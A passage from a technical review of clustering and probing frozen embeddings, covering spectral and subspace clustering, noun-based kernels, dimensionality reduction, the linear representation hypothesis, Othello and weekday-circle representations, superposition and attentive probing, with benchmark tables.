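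| Pets | 68.2 | 67.1 | 54.0 | 76.9 | 70.3 | 79.2 |
| Average | 58.8 | 57.8 | 56.9 | 63.2 | 64.7 | 68.5 |

Spectral clustering beats k-means on six datasets, ties on one and loses on eight. Its average is a point lower, even though Hu and colleagues searched over nine kernel widths for it and k-means has no comparable setting to tune.

TEMI and NTK-SC do better, but the setup gives them different data. Hu and colleagues ran the classical methods (k-means, spectral clustering and the subspace methods) directly on the test images, but trained the deep methods on the training images before applying them to the test images. On ImageNet-Dogs, the classical methods had 750 images and the deep methods had 19,500, so part of the deep methods' lead may come from seeing more images. Flowers has the opposite imbalance, with 1,020 training images and 6,149 test images, and k-means and spectral clustering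 beat all five deep methods there.

On the large datasets, the benefit of language nearly disappears. The best of the eight language-assisted methods reached 54.3% on ImageNet and 34.1% on Places-365, against 53.2% and 34.5% for TEMI. On the fine-grained datasets, language-assisted methods did best on Aircraft, Flowers and Pets, while TEMI did best on Cars and Food. Hu and colleagues suggest that nouns may not match the fine visual details that separate some of these classes. No method, including those using kernels and graphs, exceeded 26.3% on Aircraft with CLIP embeddings, although a supervised probe on DINOv2 embeddings classifies most of these images correctly.

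### Subspace methods and PRO-DSC

Subspace clustering assumes that each class lies in its own low-dimensional flat space through the origin, such as a line or a plane. A point can then be written as a combination of other points of its class, and points of other classes are of little use. EnSC looks for such a combination for each embedding $z_i$ by minimising

$$\lambda\|c_i\|_1 + \frac{1 - \lambda}{2}\|c_i\|_2^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|z_i - Zc_i\|_2^2,$$

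where the columns of $Z$ are all the embeddings, $\|c_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the point may not use itself. The first term favours few nonzero coefficients and the last favours an accurate reconstruction. Collecting the coefficients in a matrix $C$ gives the affinity $|C| + |C^\top|$, and spectral clustering does the rest.

The XOR points fit this assumption perfectly. The point $(1, 1)$ is $-1$ times $(-1, -1)$, and the two points of the other class are perpendicular to it. The graph links only opposite corners, so the clusters match the classes, even though no flat boundary can separate them. CLIP embeddings fit the assumption less well. In VLM4Cluster, EnSC averaged slightly lower than k-means, and SSC-OMP, an older method that allows each point a fixed number of nonzero coefficients, averaged 44.5%.

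PRO-DSC adapts the features to the assumption. It trains two small networks on the frozen embeddings, one that produces new features $\hat Z$ and one that produces the matrix $C$, by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \epsilon \hat Z \hat Z^\top\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat Z - \hat Z C\|_F^2 + \beta\,\Omega(C).$$

The second term again penalizes the error in writing each point as a combination of others. This error would be zero if all features were identical, but the first term prevents that by rewarding features that spread over many directions. For example, in two dimensions, with $\epsilon$ times the number of points equal to 10, the first term's log-determinant is 2.4 if all features point the same way and 3.6 if half of them are perpendicular to the other half. The third term is the sum of the $K$ smallest eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, which is zero when the graph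 falls into $K$ separate pieces. Training thus changes the features to make spectral clustering easy.

PRO-DSC averaged 63.2% accuracy, compared with EnSC's 56.9%, with gains of 22.9 points on Pets and 10.8 on CIFAR-10. But it did worse than EnSC on ImageNet and Places-365, and worse than k-means on Places-365. EnSC also used fewer images on most datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new features.

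### A kernel that contains nouns

NTK-SC keeps the frozen embeddings and changes the affinity. It first clusters the training images with k-means and selects nouns from the dictionary database WordNet whose CLIP text embeddings lie close to one centroid and not to others. Let $w_1, \dots, w_N$ be the embeddings of the selected nouns, and define a one-layer network with these as its weights:

$$g(z) = \log\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{w_k \cdot z/\tau}.$$

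The neural tangent kernel is what Calder and Lee call the neural kernel, the inner product of the gradients of a network's output for two inputs. Here the gradient with respect to $w_k$ is $s_k(z)\,z/\tau$, where $s_k(z)$ is the probability that the softmax function gives noun $k$ for image $z$. Multiplying the gradients for two images and adding over all nouns gives

$$\mathcal{K}(z_i, z_j) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\,(z_i \cdot z_j)\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k(z_i)\,s_k(z_j).$$

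The affinity is the visual similarity multiplied by the overlap in nouns. Suppose photo A gets the probabilities 0.9 for "husky" and 0.1 for "malamute", photo B gets 0.8 and 0.2, and photo C gets 0.1 and 0.9. A has a cosine of 0.80 with B and 0.85 with C, so it is closer to C by appearance alone. The noun overlap is 0.74 for A and B but 0.18 for A and C. The products are 0.59 and 0.15, so the kernel links A to B much more strongly than to C.

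Peng and colleagues keep only links between mutual nearest neighbours under this kernel. They also build one affinity matrix for each of seven phrasings, such as "a photo of the large" followed by the noun. They combine the matrices with learned weights $\beta_b$ by repeating the update

$$\hat A \leftarrow \sum_b \frac{\beta_b}{1 + \mu}\,S_b \hat A S_b^\top + \frac{\mu}{1 + \mu}\,I,$$

where $S_b$ is the normalised affinity matrix for phrasing $b$ and $\mu = 0.1$. Each update raises the affinity of two images if the images linked to them are similar. Ordinary spectral clustering on the result gives the clusters.

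The information in the kernel can matter a lot. On ImageNet-Dogs in VLM4Cluster, k-means scored 60.3%, spectral clustering with a Gaussian kernel 43.9% and NTK-SC 80.9%. The two spectral methods differ in how they measure similarity and which graph links they keep. A Gaussian kernel on CLIP embeddings only rescales the cosine similarity, while NTK-SC adds knowledge about dog breeds from the text encoder.

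The averages over eight datasets in the paper by Peng and colleagues allow a rough division of the gain:

| Embedding and method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image embedding, k-means | 63.7% |
| Image embedding, best of six standard kernels | 64.6% |
| Image embedding joined to a text embedding, k-means | 71.3% |
| Same joined embedding, best of six standard kernels | 71.1% |
| NTK-SC | 76.3% |

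Joining a text embedding built from the selected nouns to each image embedding adds 7.6 points even with k-means, and standard kernels don't improve on that. Multiplying the image and text similarities and combining the phrasings adds another 5 points, so the design of the affinity also matters.

The comparison favours NTK-SC on ImageNet data because ImageNet's classes are WordNet entries, so the noun list includes the names of the 15 dog breeds, although the method has to find them without labels. NTK-SC showed no gain on CIFAR-20, whose classes are broad categories. It scored 52.7% there, against 52.8% for plain spectral clustering. VLM4Cluster was led by developers of NTK-SC, which is a reason to look for independent replications.

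Baseline results on ImageNet-Dogs also vary between papers. In the NTK-SC paper, Gaussian spectral clustering beat k-means by 70.6% to 60.9%, the reverse of the result in VLM4Cluster. The NTK-SC paper keeps only links between mutual neighbours, while VLM4Cluster defines the Gaussian affinity over all pairs. The dense graph may explain spectral clustering's low score in VLM4Cluster, since dogs of different breeds look alike and contribute many links between classes. The CLIP weights may also differ. CLUBench reports 51.6% and 51.4% for the two methods, and Peng and colleagues quote an earlier k-means result of 38.1%, all with a CLIP ViT-B/32. A difference of a few points on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

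### Reducing the embeddings with t-SNE or UMAP first

Another way to use neighbourhoods is to reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions before clustering. The t-SNE method turns the distances around each point into probabilities of being neighbours, then moves points in a plane until their distances give similar probabilities. UMAP, which Lowe and colleagues applied before clustering, works similarly. Both start from a graph of neighbours, as spectral clustering does.

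*Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* compared five ways to reduce embeddings to two dimensions. Each test used 6,000 cropped wildlife photos, 200 for each of 30 bird or mammal species. The table gives the V-measure (NMI normalized by the mean of the two entropies), averaged over five encoders and all clustering methods.

| Reduction to two dimensions | Average V-measure |
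|---|---|
| t-SNE | 0.737 |
| UMAP | 0.729 |
| Isomap, which preserves distances along chains of neighbours | 0.480 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.372 |
| Kernel principal component analysis, Gaussian kernel | 0.354 |

Kernel principal component analysis did no better than the linear version, so a nonlinear kernel was not enough by itself. The comparison puts both at a disadvantage, because two principal components are few for separating 30 species. It shows which method gives the most useful two-dimensional map, but doesn't show that t-SNE beats clustering in the original space or on 50 principal components.

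The encoder mattered here as well. Averaged over all reductions and clustering methods, the V-measure was 0.817 for DINOv3, 0.769 for DINOv2 and between 0.597 and 0.652 for CLIP, SigLIP and the biology model BioCLIP 2. HDBSCAN on t-SNE-reduced DINOv3 embeddings reached 0.943 without being given the number of species. It set aside 1.14% of the images as outliers, and giving each cluster one species name labelled 94.6% of the rest correctly. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges similar groups, reached 0.958 when given the true number of species.

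The clusters that HDBSCAN and other density-based methods find on a t-SNE map depend on the map's distortions as well as on the embeddings, because t-SNE expands dense groups, shrinks sparse ones and doesn't preserve the distances between well-separated groups. DBSCAN, an older density-based method, split the 30 bird species into an average of 256 clusters on the same kind of map and rejected more than a quarter of the images as outliers. The fast version of t-SNE is also practical only in two or three dimensions, so the paper recommends UMAP when later analysis needs more dimensions.

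## Features that no single direction encodes

In the simplest case, one direction in the embedding encodes the property of interest, and a linear probe only has to find that direction. Researchers have documented several other arrangements, mostly in language models, where the embedding is the vector a layer computes for a word. In these cases, classification often still works, but reading off a number or handling a new combination of properties fails.

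### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions in their vector space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions:

- **Subspace:** the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen".
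- **Measurement:** a linear probe can predict the value of the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They make the first version exact for concepts with two values. A language model computes a vector $\lambda$ for the text so far and has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every possible next word $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)}$. A concept $W$, such as male or female, comes with pairs of words $(y_0, y_1)$ that differ only in that concept. The direction $\bar\gamma_W$ represents $W$ if every pair satisfies

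$$\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_W, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where $\alpha$ may differ between pairs. The measurement version then follows from the formula for the probabilities. If the next word is either $y_0$ or $y_1$, the log-odds of $y_1$ are $\lambda \cdot (\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)) = \alpha\,\lambda \cdot \bar\gamma_W$. The same direction therefore predicts the choice between "king" and "queen" and between "roi" and "reine". For interventions, Park and his co-authors define a second direction from pairs of contexts. They prove that adding it to $\lambda$ changes the odds for the concept but not for concepts that can vary independently of it.

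Training does not fix the angles between these vectors, because multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by the inverse transpose of $A$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore propose an inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular, and estimate it as $\bar\gamma^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma'$. This is the ordinary inner product after whitening the word vectors, so the choice of inner product affects k-means and the Gaussian kernel but not linear separability.

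*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the linear representation hypothesis to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and represents categories as polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and corners. A forum article, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that such polytopes and right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

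Vectors can be linearly separable even when their effects on a model's output are not additive. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, copied the vector at the end of an instruction into a run of the model without the instruction. The vectors for different tasks are linearly separable, so a linear probe can tell which task the instruction sets. However, copying them at two layers together raised the rank of the correct answer by more than the sum of the effects of copying at each layer alone.

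### Othello: changing the labels instead of the probe

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games, each written as a list of the squares played. The training data included no board positions, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

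They then trained probes on the model's 512-dimensional vectors to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20% of squares at every layer, while a probe with one hidden layer was wrong for 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of nonlinear probe was wrong for more than 25% on an untrained copy of the model, so its success depended on what the model had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

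In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the probe linear but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player ("mine" or "yours") instead of by its colour.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
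| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The players alternate, so the colour of "my" discs alternates too:

| | Odd moves | Even moves |
|---|---|---|
| Disc is "mine" | Black | White |
| Disc is "yours" | White | Black |

This is the XOR pattern. With ownership on one axis and odd or even moves on the other, black and white each occupy two opposite corners, so no flat boundary separates them. A linear probe can still detect empty squares. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, so a probe that identified all of them and got the colour of the others right half the time would reach 76.5% accuracy, close to the linear probe's 75.0%.

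A nonlinear probe handles this pattern by combining ownership with the turn. Linear probes also work if the labels are changed, or if one probe is trained on odd moves and another on even moves. Separate linear probes are an option whenever the variable that reverses the labels is known. For example, if diseased tissue looks darker than healthy tissue in slides from one laboratory and lighter in slides from another, one linear probe per laboratory is enough.

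Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They added the "mine" or "yours" vector to flip a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for an intervention based on the nonlinear probe and 2.72 without intervention. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe with labels relative to the player works even on a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used seven model families to retest the broader claim that language models learn the board, and reported more direct evidence for it.

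In Othello, a linear probe fails to recover class membership under one choice of labels but succeeds under another. Nanda and colleagues point out that the natural choice may not be obvious beforehand. A neuron that stores the square of a distance encodes the square linearly but the distance itself nonlinearly.

### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position.

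Engels et al. looked for features that no single direction encodes by using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary entries and examined the planes that the groups span. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months.

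Two linear regressions can read a position on a circle. For the days, with number $\alpha$, one predicts $\cos(2\pi\alpha/7)$ and the other $\sin(2\pi\alpha/7)$. Engels and colleagues fitted such a probe to the top five principal components. A single linear regression cannot predict the day's number, however, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle and six apart in number. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle, the best linear fit gives:

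| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Linear prediction | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

The $R^2$ is 0.66, but the order is wrong at both ends. Computing the angle from the predicted sine and cosine gives the correct number, so the only nonlinear step is a fixed formula.

Classification works better. The days are the corners of a regular heptagon, so one linear score per day identifies all seven. A line can also separate the weekend from the weekdays, because the days in each group are next to each other on the circle. No line in that plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, although other dimensions of the embedding may separate them.

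Engels and colleagues also tested whether the models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 such problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. In early layers, the researchers moved the day's point on the circle and replaced everything else in the vector with its average. This changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector from another day. GPT-2 also has a circle but solved only 8 problems, so having a circle does not guarantee this ability.

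### Seven points or a continuous ring

If the ring were a continuous code for time, a point between Monday and Tuesday would mean something like Monday night. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday, which gives this some support. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea in more detail, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

Moving a weekday's vector around the ring in equal steps at an early layer changed later layers and the output little near each day, and most of the change happened between days. Across sentences with 22 different clock times, most of the variation with clock time lay along a separate direction, at 88° to the plane of the weekdays. Within the plane, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of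 similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large step outside the plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

Sentences that express uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps between days on the ring either. The vector moved along one day's radius towards the centre instead of around the ring towards the other day.

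The days are also harder to tell apart in ordinary text than the ring suggests. In excerpts from web pages, vectors for the same day were spread over 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days are 0.90 radii apart. Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the average over seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, the spread fell to 0.23 radii and seven clusters appeared. Subtracting this average therefore removed most of the overlap without a kernel.

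Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the ring for weekdays encodes class membership and little else. If so, a probe trained to read the time of day from a position between two days would probably fail. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are a discrete concept, so colour or another continuous quantity might behave differently.

### Helices and other curves

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) lists reports of models representing numbers on a helix, on circles for their decimal digits, and on a straight line. A helix combines a line and a circle, since one coordinate increases steadily while two others go around a circle.

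Suppose a model places the number $n$, from 0 to 99, at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \frac{n}{100}\right).$$

A linear probe can read $n$ from the third coordinate, but 47 and 48 differ by only 0.01 there, compared with 0.62 on the circle. With noise of 0.05 in each coordinate, the linear reading is off by about 5, while the angle gives the last digit to within about 0.1. A nonlinear readout can be more precise by taking the tens from the third coordinate and the units from the circle, although the tens remain uncertain with this much noise.

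*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents the number of characters since the last line break, which a model needs in order to predict line breaks. Linear regression probes predict the count, and the average vectors for each count form a helix-like curve in the top three principal components. Gurnee and colleagues reported a similar curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025.

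The statistics of text may explain these curves. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) relates the shape of a representation to the structure of the underlying concept, and Karkada and colleagues argued in 2026 that symmetries in language produce such shapes. Suppose the similarity between two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are. The matrix of similarities then stays the same if every day moves forward by one, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. If similarity falls smoothly with distance, the leading pair after the constant eigenvector places the days on a circle. Theory shows that contrastive training learns leading eigenvectors of this kind, so a circle may reflect the data even if the model never uses it in a calculation.

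Curvature can also make classes harder to separate. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a linear probe benefits only from the straight-line distance between two classes on a curved surface, not from the longer distance along it. For example, two points 3 units apart along a circle of radius 1 are about 2 units apart in a straight line. A nonlinear probe can recover the difference if noise moves points only along the circle. If the two classes are instead single points blurred equally in all directions, a flat boundary is already the best possible one.

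A linear probe can work even when the representation is curved. In the simulation from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, the untrained network bent a flat square of inputs into a saddle, but the linear probe still worked because the bending was in directions that don't affect its output.

Vision encoders can produce rings too. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, trained an encoder on videos of a swinging pendulum. With a two-dimensional embedding, the frames form a ring ordered by the pendulum's angle. They again probed for the sine and cosine, but the embedding was not a linear function of them, so they put a fixed set of random nonlinear features before the linear readout. A linear readout can recover sine and cosine from a two-dimensional ring only if the ring is a stretched circle and each angle lies where the stretching would put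 it. For a dot moving across the frame, with a 512-dimensional embedding, a plain linear readout was enough.

### Superposition

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition, in which a layer with $n$ dimensions linearly represents many more than $n$ features. This is possible because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. If only a few features are active at a time, the interference between them stays small.

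Neurons can respond to several concepts without superposition. If two neurons encode two concepts along perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both concepts, but a linear probe reads each concept perfectly. This code is not in superposition under the definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). The paper calls a feature's superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature, and nonlinear if only a nonlinear decoder can.

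Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe the same gap as the difference between linear representation and linear accessibility. Suppose the embedding is $y = Wz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of all the concepts and at most $k$ of them are active. If there are $D$ concepts, a nonlinear method can recover $z$ from roughly $k \ln(D/k)$ dimensions. A linear one needs roughly $\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\ln(D/k)$. Ignoring constant factors, for a million concepts this gives:

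| Concepts active at once | Dimensions for nonlinear recovery | Dimensions for linear recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 |
| 100 | 920 | 20,000 |

In a model, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for linear readout in the first case but not in the second. The number of concepts active at once matters much more than the total number. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can store a number of features that grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if a linear decoder has to recover each one.

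### New combinations of features

When features are in superposition, a linear probe can work on its training data but fail when features occur together in a new combination. For example, suppose three concepts are represented in two dimensions by unit vectors $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ at 120° to each other. Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. The task is to tell whether the strength of concept 1, $z_1$, exceeds 0.5. The training data contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3, as in the set-up of Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

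If a probe's score does not depend on concept 2, its weight vector $w$ satisfies $w \cdot w_2 = 0$. If we scale $w$ so that $w \cdot w_1 = 1$, then $w \cdot w_3 = -1$, because the three unit vectors add up to zero. The probe's score is therefore $z_1 - z_3$. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies every training example correctly, because $z_3$ is zero whenever concept 1 is active.

When concepts 1 and 3 occur together, concept 3 cancels part of concept 1's signal. For $z_1 = 0.8$ and $z_3 = 0.6$, the score is 0.2 and the probe wrongly outputs no. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe's accuracy on this combination is 62.5%. The embedding still determines the answer, because each point comes from only one set of strengths with at most two active concepts. A sparse decoder can find this set, but no single linear probe can isolate concept 1 from both of the others.

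In simulations with up to 10,000 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a sparse decoder that searches, separately for each input, for a few active concepts that reproduce the embedding, using a penalty like EnSC's. Given the true concept directions, it reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations for every number of concepts tested. When it had to learn the directions, it was more accurate than the linear probe with up to 500 concepts (92% versus 83%) but less accurate with larger numbers. Sparse autoencoders, which replace the search with one pass through a trained network, gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the original vectors.

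The gap nearly disappears on Gemma 2 2B. Across eight text classification tasks, the linear probe averaged 95.6%, the sparse decoder 95.8% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. However, these tests contain only combinations of concepts seen in training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations in natural text. Theory and simulation support the failure well, but nobody has measured how often it affects real embeddings. Someone whose probe will face new combinations can check for it by leaving one combination out of training, for example by excluding diseased patients from one hospital and then testing on them.

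### Convex regions in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 that concepts in DINOv2 form convex regions instead of directions. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. On this account, each token's vector is a sum of several weighted averages, such as one for the kind of animal, one for colour and one for texture. Each is an average of a few typical examples, or archetypes. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum.

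The structure of a transformer makes this plausible, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights, and the network adds the outputs of its heads. Language models may contain similar structures. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* cites a report of Minkowski sums in a model trained to multiply, and *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites a proposal to decompose a model's internal vectors into Minkowski sums of low-dimensional curves and surfaces.

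In the two-strip example, "rabbit" and "dog" are two points and colour varies along a line segment. The Minkowski sum of the points and the segment is two parallel segments, which a linear probe can separate but k-means may not.

A hyperplane can separate any two closed, bounded convex regions that do not overlap, so a linear probe can distinguish any two classes that occupy such regions. But a single hyperplane may not separate one region from all the others. For example, if grey lies halfway between black and white, no hyperplane separates it from both.

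Convex regions cause more trouble for continuous values and for interventions. A convex region ends at its archetypes, so moving further along a direction doesn't always mean more of the concept. Beyond the most typical rabbit, the vectors no longer correspond to anything the encoder produces for real images. It can also be impossible to tell how much each mixture contributes. If two mixtures vary along the same direction, each between 0 and 1, a total of 1 could come from 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or two halves. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can recover the separate contributions from that direction alone.

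## Information spread over many tokens

A linear probe can fail on a property that is linearly readable in individual tokens if pooling the tokens into one vector discards the signal. A transformer outputs one vector per token, so a 224 × 224 image cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 196 patch vectors. The probe usually receives only their average or the CLS token. If the signal is lost at this step, a kernel method or neural network on the pooled vector fails as well.

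### How pooling removes a signal

Suppose that, for a direction $w$ and a patch's token $z$, $w \cdot z$ is 1 if the patch shows a tumour and 0 if it is healthy, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each scan has 196 patches, and half of the scans have one tumour patch while the rest have none. Calling a scan diseased when $w \cdot z$ exceeds 0.7 for any patch is right for about 95% of scans. Averaging the tokens first shrinks the tumour's contribution to 1/196, or about 0.005, but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 0.2/14, or about 0.014. The best threshold on the average is right for 57% of scans.

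Averaging tokens can remove all the information that distinguishes two images. If one image has the tokens $v$ and $-v$ and another has two zero vectors, both averages are zero, so no probe on the average can tell the images apart.

The CLS token is more flexible than a plain average because in every layer it averages the tokens with weights that depend on their content. The signals it keeps depend on the pretraining objective. Contrastive methods and DINO apply their loss to a single vector per view, which therefore has to summarise the image, while other methods don't require this.

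### Masked image modelling

In masked image modelling, a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The best-known version is the masked autoencoder (MAE), which He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, trained as follows:

1. Cut the image into patches and remove a random 75% of them.
2. Run the encoder on the remaining patches, 49 out of 196.
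3. Give a small second network, the decoder, the encoded patches and a placeholder for each missing one.
4. Train both networks to predict the pixels of the missing patches, with the mean squared error as the loss.

After pretraining, the decoder is no longer needed. The loss applies only to the missing patches, so nothing forces the CLS token to represent the whole image.

The table compares the ImageNet scores of linear probes on MAE's CLS token with those of fine-tuned versions of the same encoders. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size. The fine-tuned scores come from He and colleagues, and the probe scores from Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*.

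| MAE encoder | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 67.8% | 83.6% |
| ViT-L | 75.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-H | 77.0% | 86.9% |

Fine-tuning at a higher resolution raised the ViT-H score to 87.8%, the best result at the time for training on ImageNet-1k alone. Reducing the decoder from its usual eight blocks to one lowered ViT-L's probe accuracy from 73.5% to 65.5%, but barely changed its fine-tuned accuracy (84.9% to 84.8%). Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, and that a deep decoder does this work instead of the encoder.

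Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tuned only the last block of MAE's ViT-L encoder, which raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. MoCo v3, a contrastive encoder, had higher linear-probe accuracy than MAE but did worse once one or more blocks were fine-tuned. They conclude that MAE's features are strong but nonlinear. The gain could also come from better pooling, because a transformer block moves information between tokens as well as transforming each token separately. But fine-tuning only the block's MLP, which transforms each token separately, gave 79.1%, so most of the gain did not require changing how information moves between tokens.

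### Where the summary token looks

Przewięźlikowski and colleagues measured how the CLS token divides its attention among the patches. The entropy of these weights is highest, at 5.28, when all 196 patches have equal weight. Averaged over the layers, it was 5.03 for MAE and 4.70 for DINO, equivalent to even attention over about 150 and 110 patches. In the deeper layers, MAE's CLS token gave 40 to 50% of its attention to itself. Fine-tuning MAE for classification made its attention to the patches about as selective as that of contrastive encoders.

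### Attentive probing

This suggests keeping the tokens frozen and learning only how to weight them. An attentive probe does so with a learned vector $q$, called a query:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot z_j}}, \qquad \bar z = \sum_i s_i z_i, \qquad \text{score}_c = w_c \cdot \bar z + b_c.$$

Training fits $q$ together with the classifier's weights $w_c$ and offsets $b_c$. If $q = 0$, the probe reduces to average pooling. In the tumour example, setting $q = 10w$ raises the weight on a tumour patch whose reading is exactly 1 from 0.5% of the total to about 94%.

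For fixed weights $s_i$, the scores are linear in the tokens. But the weights depend on the tokens through the softmax, so the probe as a whole is nonlinear. The nonlinearity is limited because $\bar z$ is still a weighted average of the original tokens. If the probe succeeds, a linear classifier can predict the class from such an average.

With 768 numbers per token and 1,000 classes, a linear head has 769,000 parameters, and the query adds only 768. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy Przewięźlikowski and colleagues obtained with linear classifiers after three kinds of pooling. SimMIM is another encoder trained to reconstruct pixels.

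| Encoder | Average of patches | CLS token | One learned query |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM, ViT-B | 54.3% | 51.5% | 62.8% |
| MAE, ViT-B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| MAE, ViT-L | 73.0% | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| DINO, ViT-B | 71.1% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 83.5% |

For DINO, the learned query did slightly worse than the CLS token, which already pools selectively. The gains for masked encoders were larger on fine-grained tasks. On Stanford Cars, the learned query raised MAE's accuracy from 31.8% to 58.8%, probably because car models differ in small details that occupy few patches.

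### How much the gain depends on pretraining

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many forms of attentive probing and proposes a cheaper one with several queries $u_1, \dots, u_M$. Each query computes its own weights $s_{ij}$ and fills one part of the output vector:

$$y_j = W_j \sum_i s_{ij} z_i, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_j \cdot z_i}}{\sum_l e^{u_j \cdot z_l}}.$$

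The matrix $W_j$ maps the pooled vector to fewer dimensions, and a linear classifier reads the parts $y_1, \dots, y_M$ joined together. For MAE ViT-B on ImageNet, the cost and accuracy were:

| Method | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the CLS token | 0.77 million | 67.7% |
| One query | 0.77 million | 71.7% |
| 48 queries, output of 96 numbers | 0.21 million | 70.3% |
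| 32 queries, output of 768 numbers | 1.38 million | 75.6% |
| Fine-tuning the whole encoder | 87 million | 83.6% |

The probe with 48 queries beats the linear probe while using about a quarter as many parameters, so better pooling helps even without a larger probe. Removing the matrices lowered the score of a probe with 12 queries from 75.1% to 72.1%, close to the score for one query.

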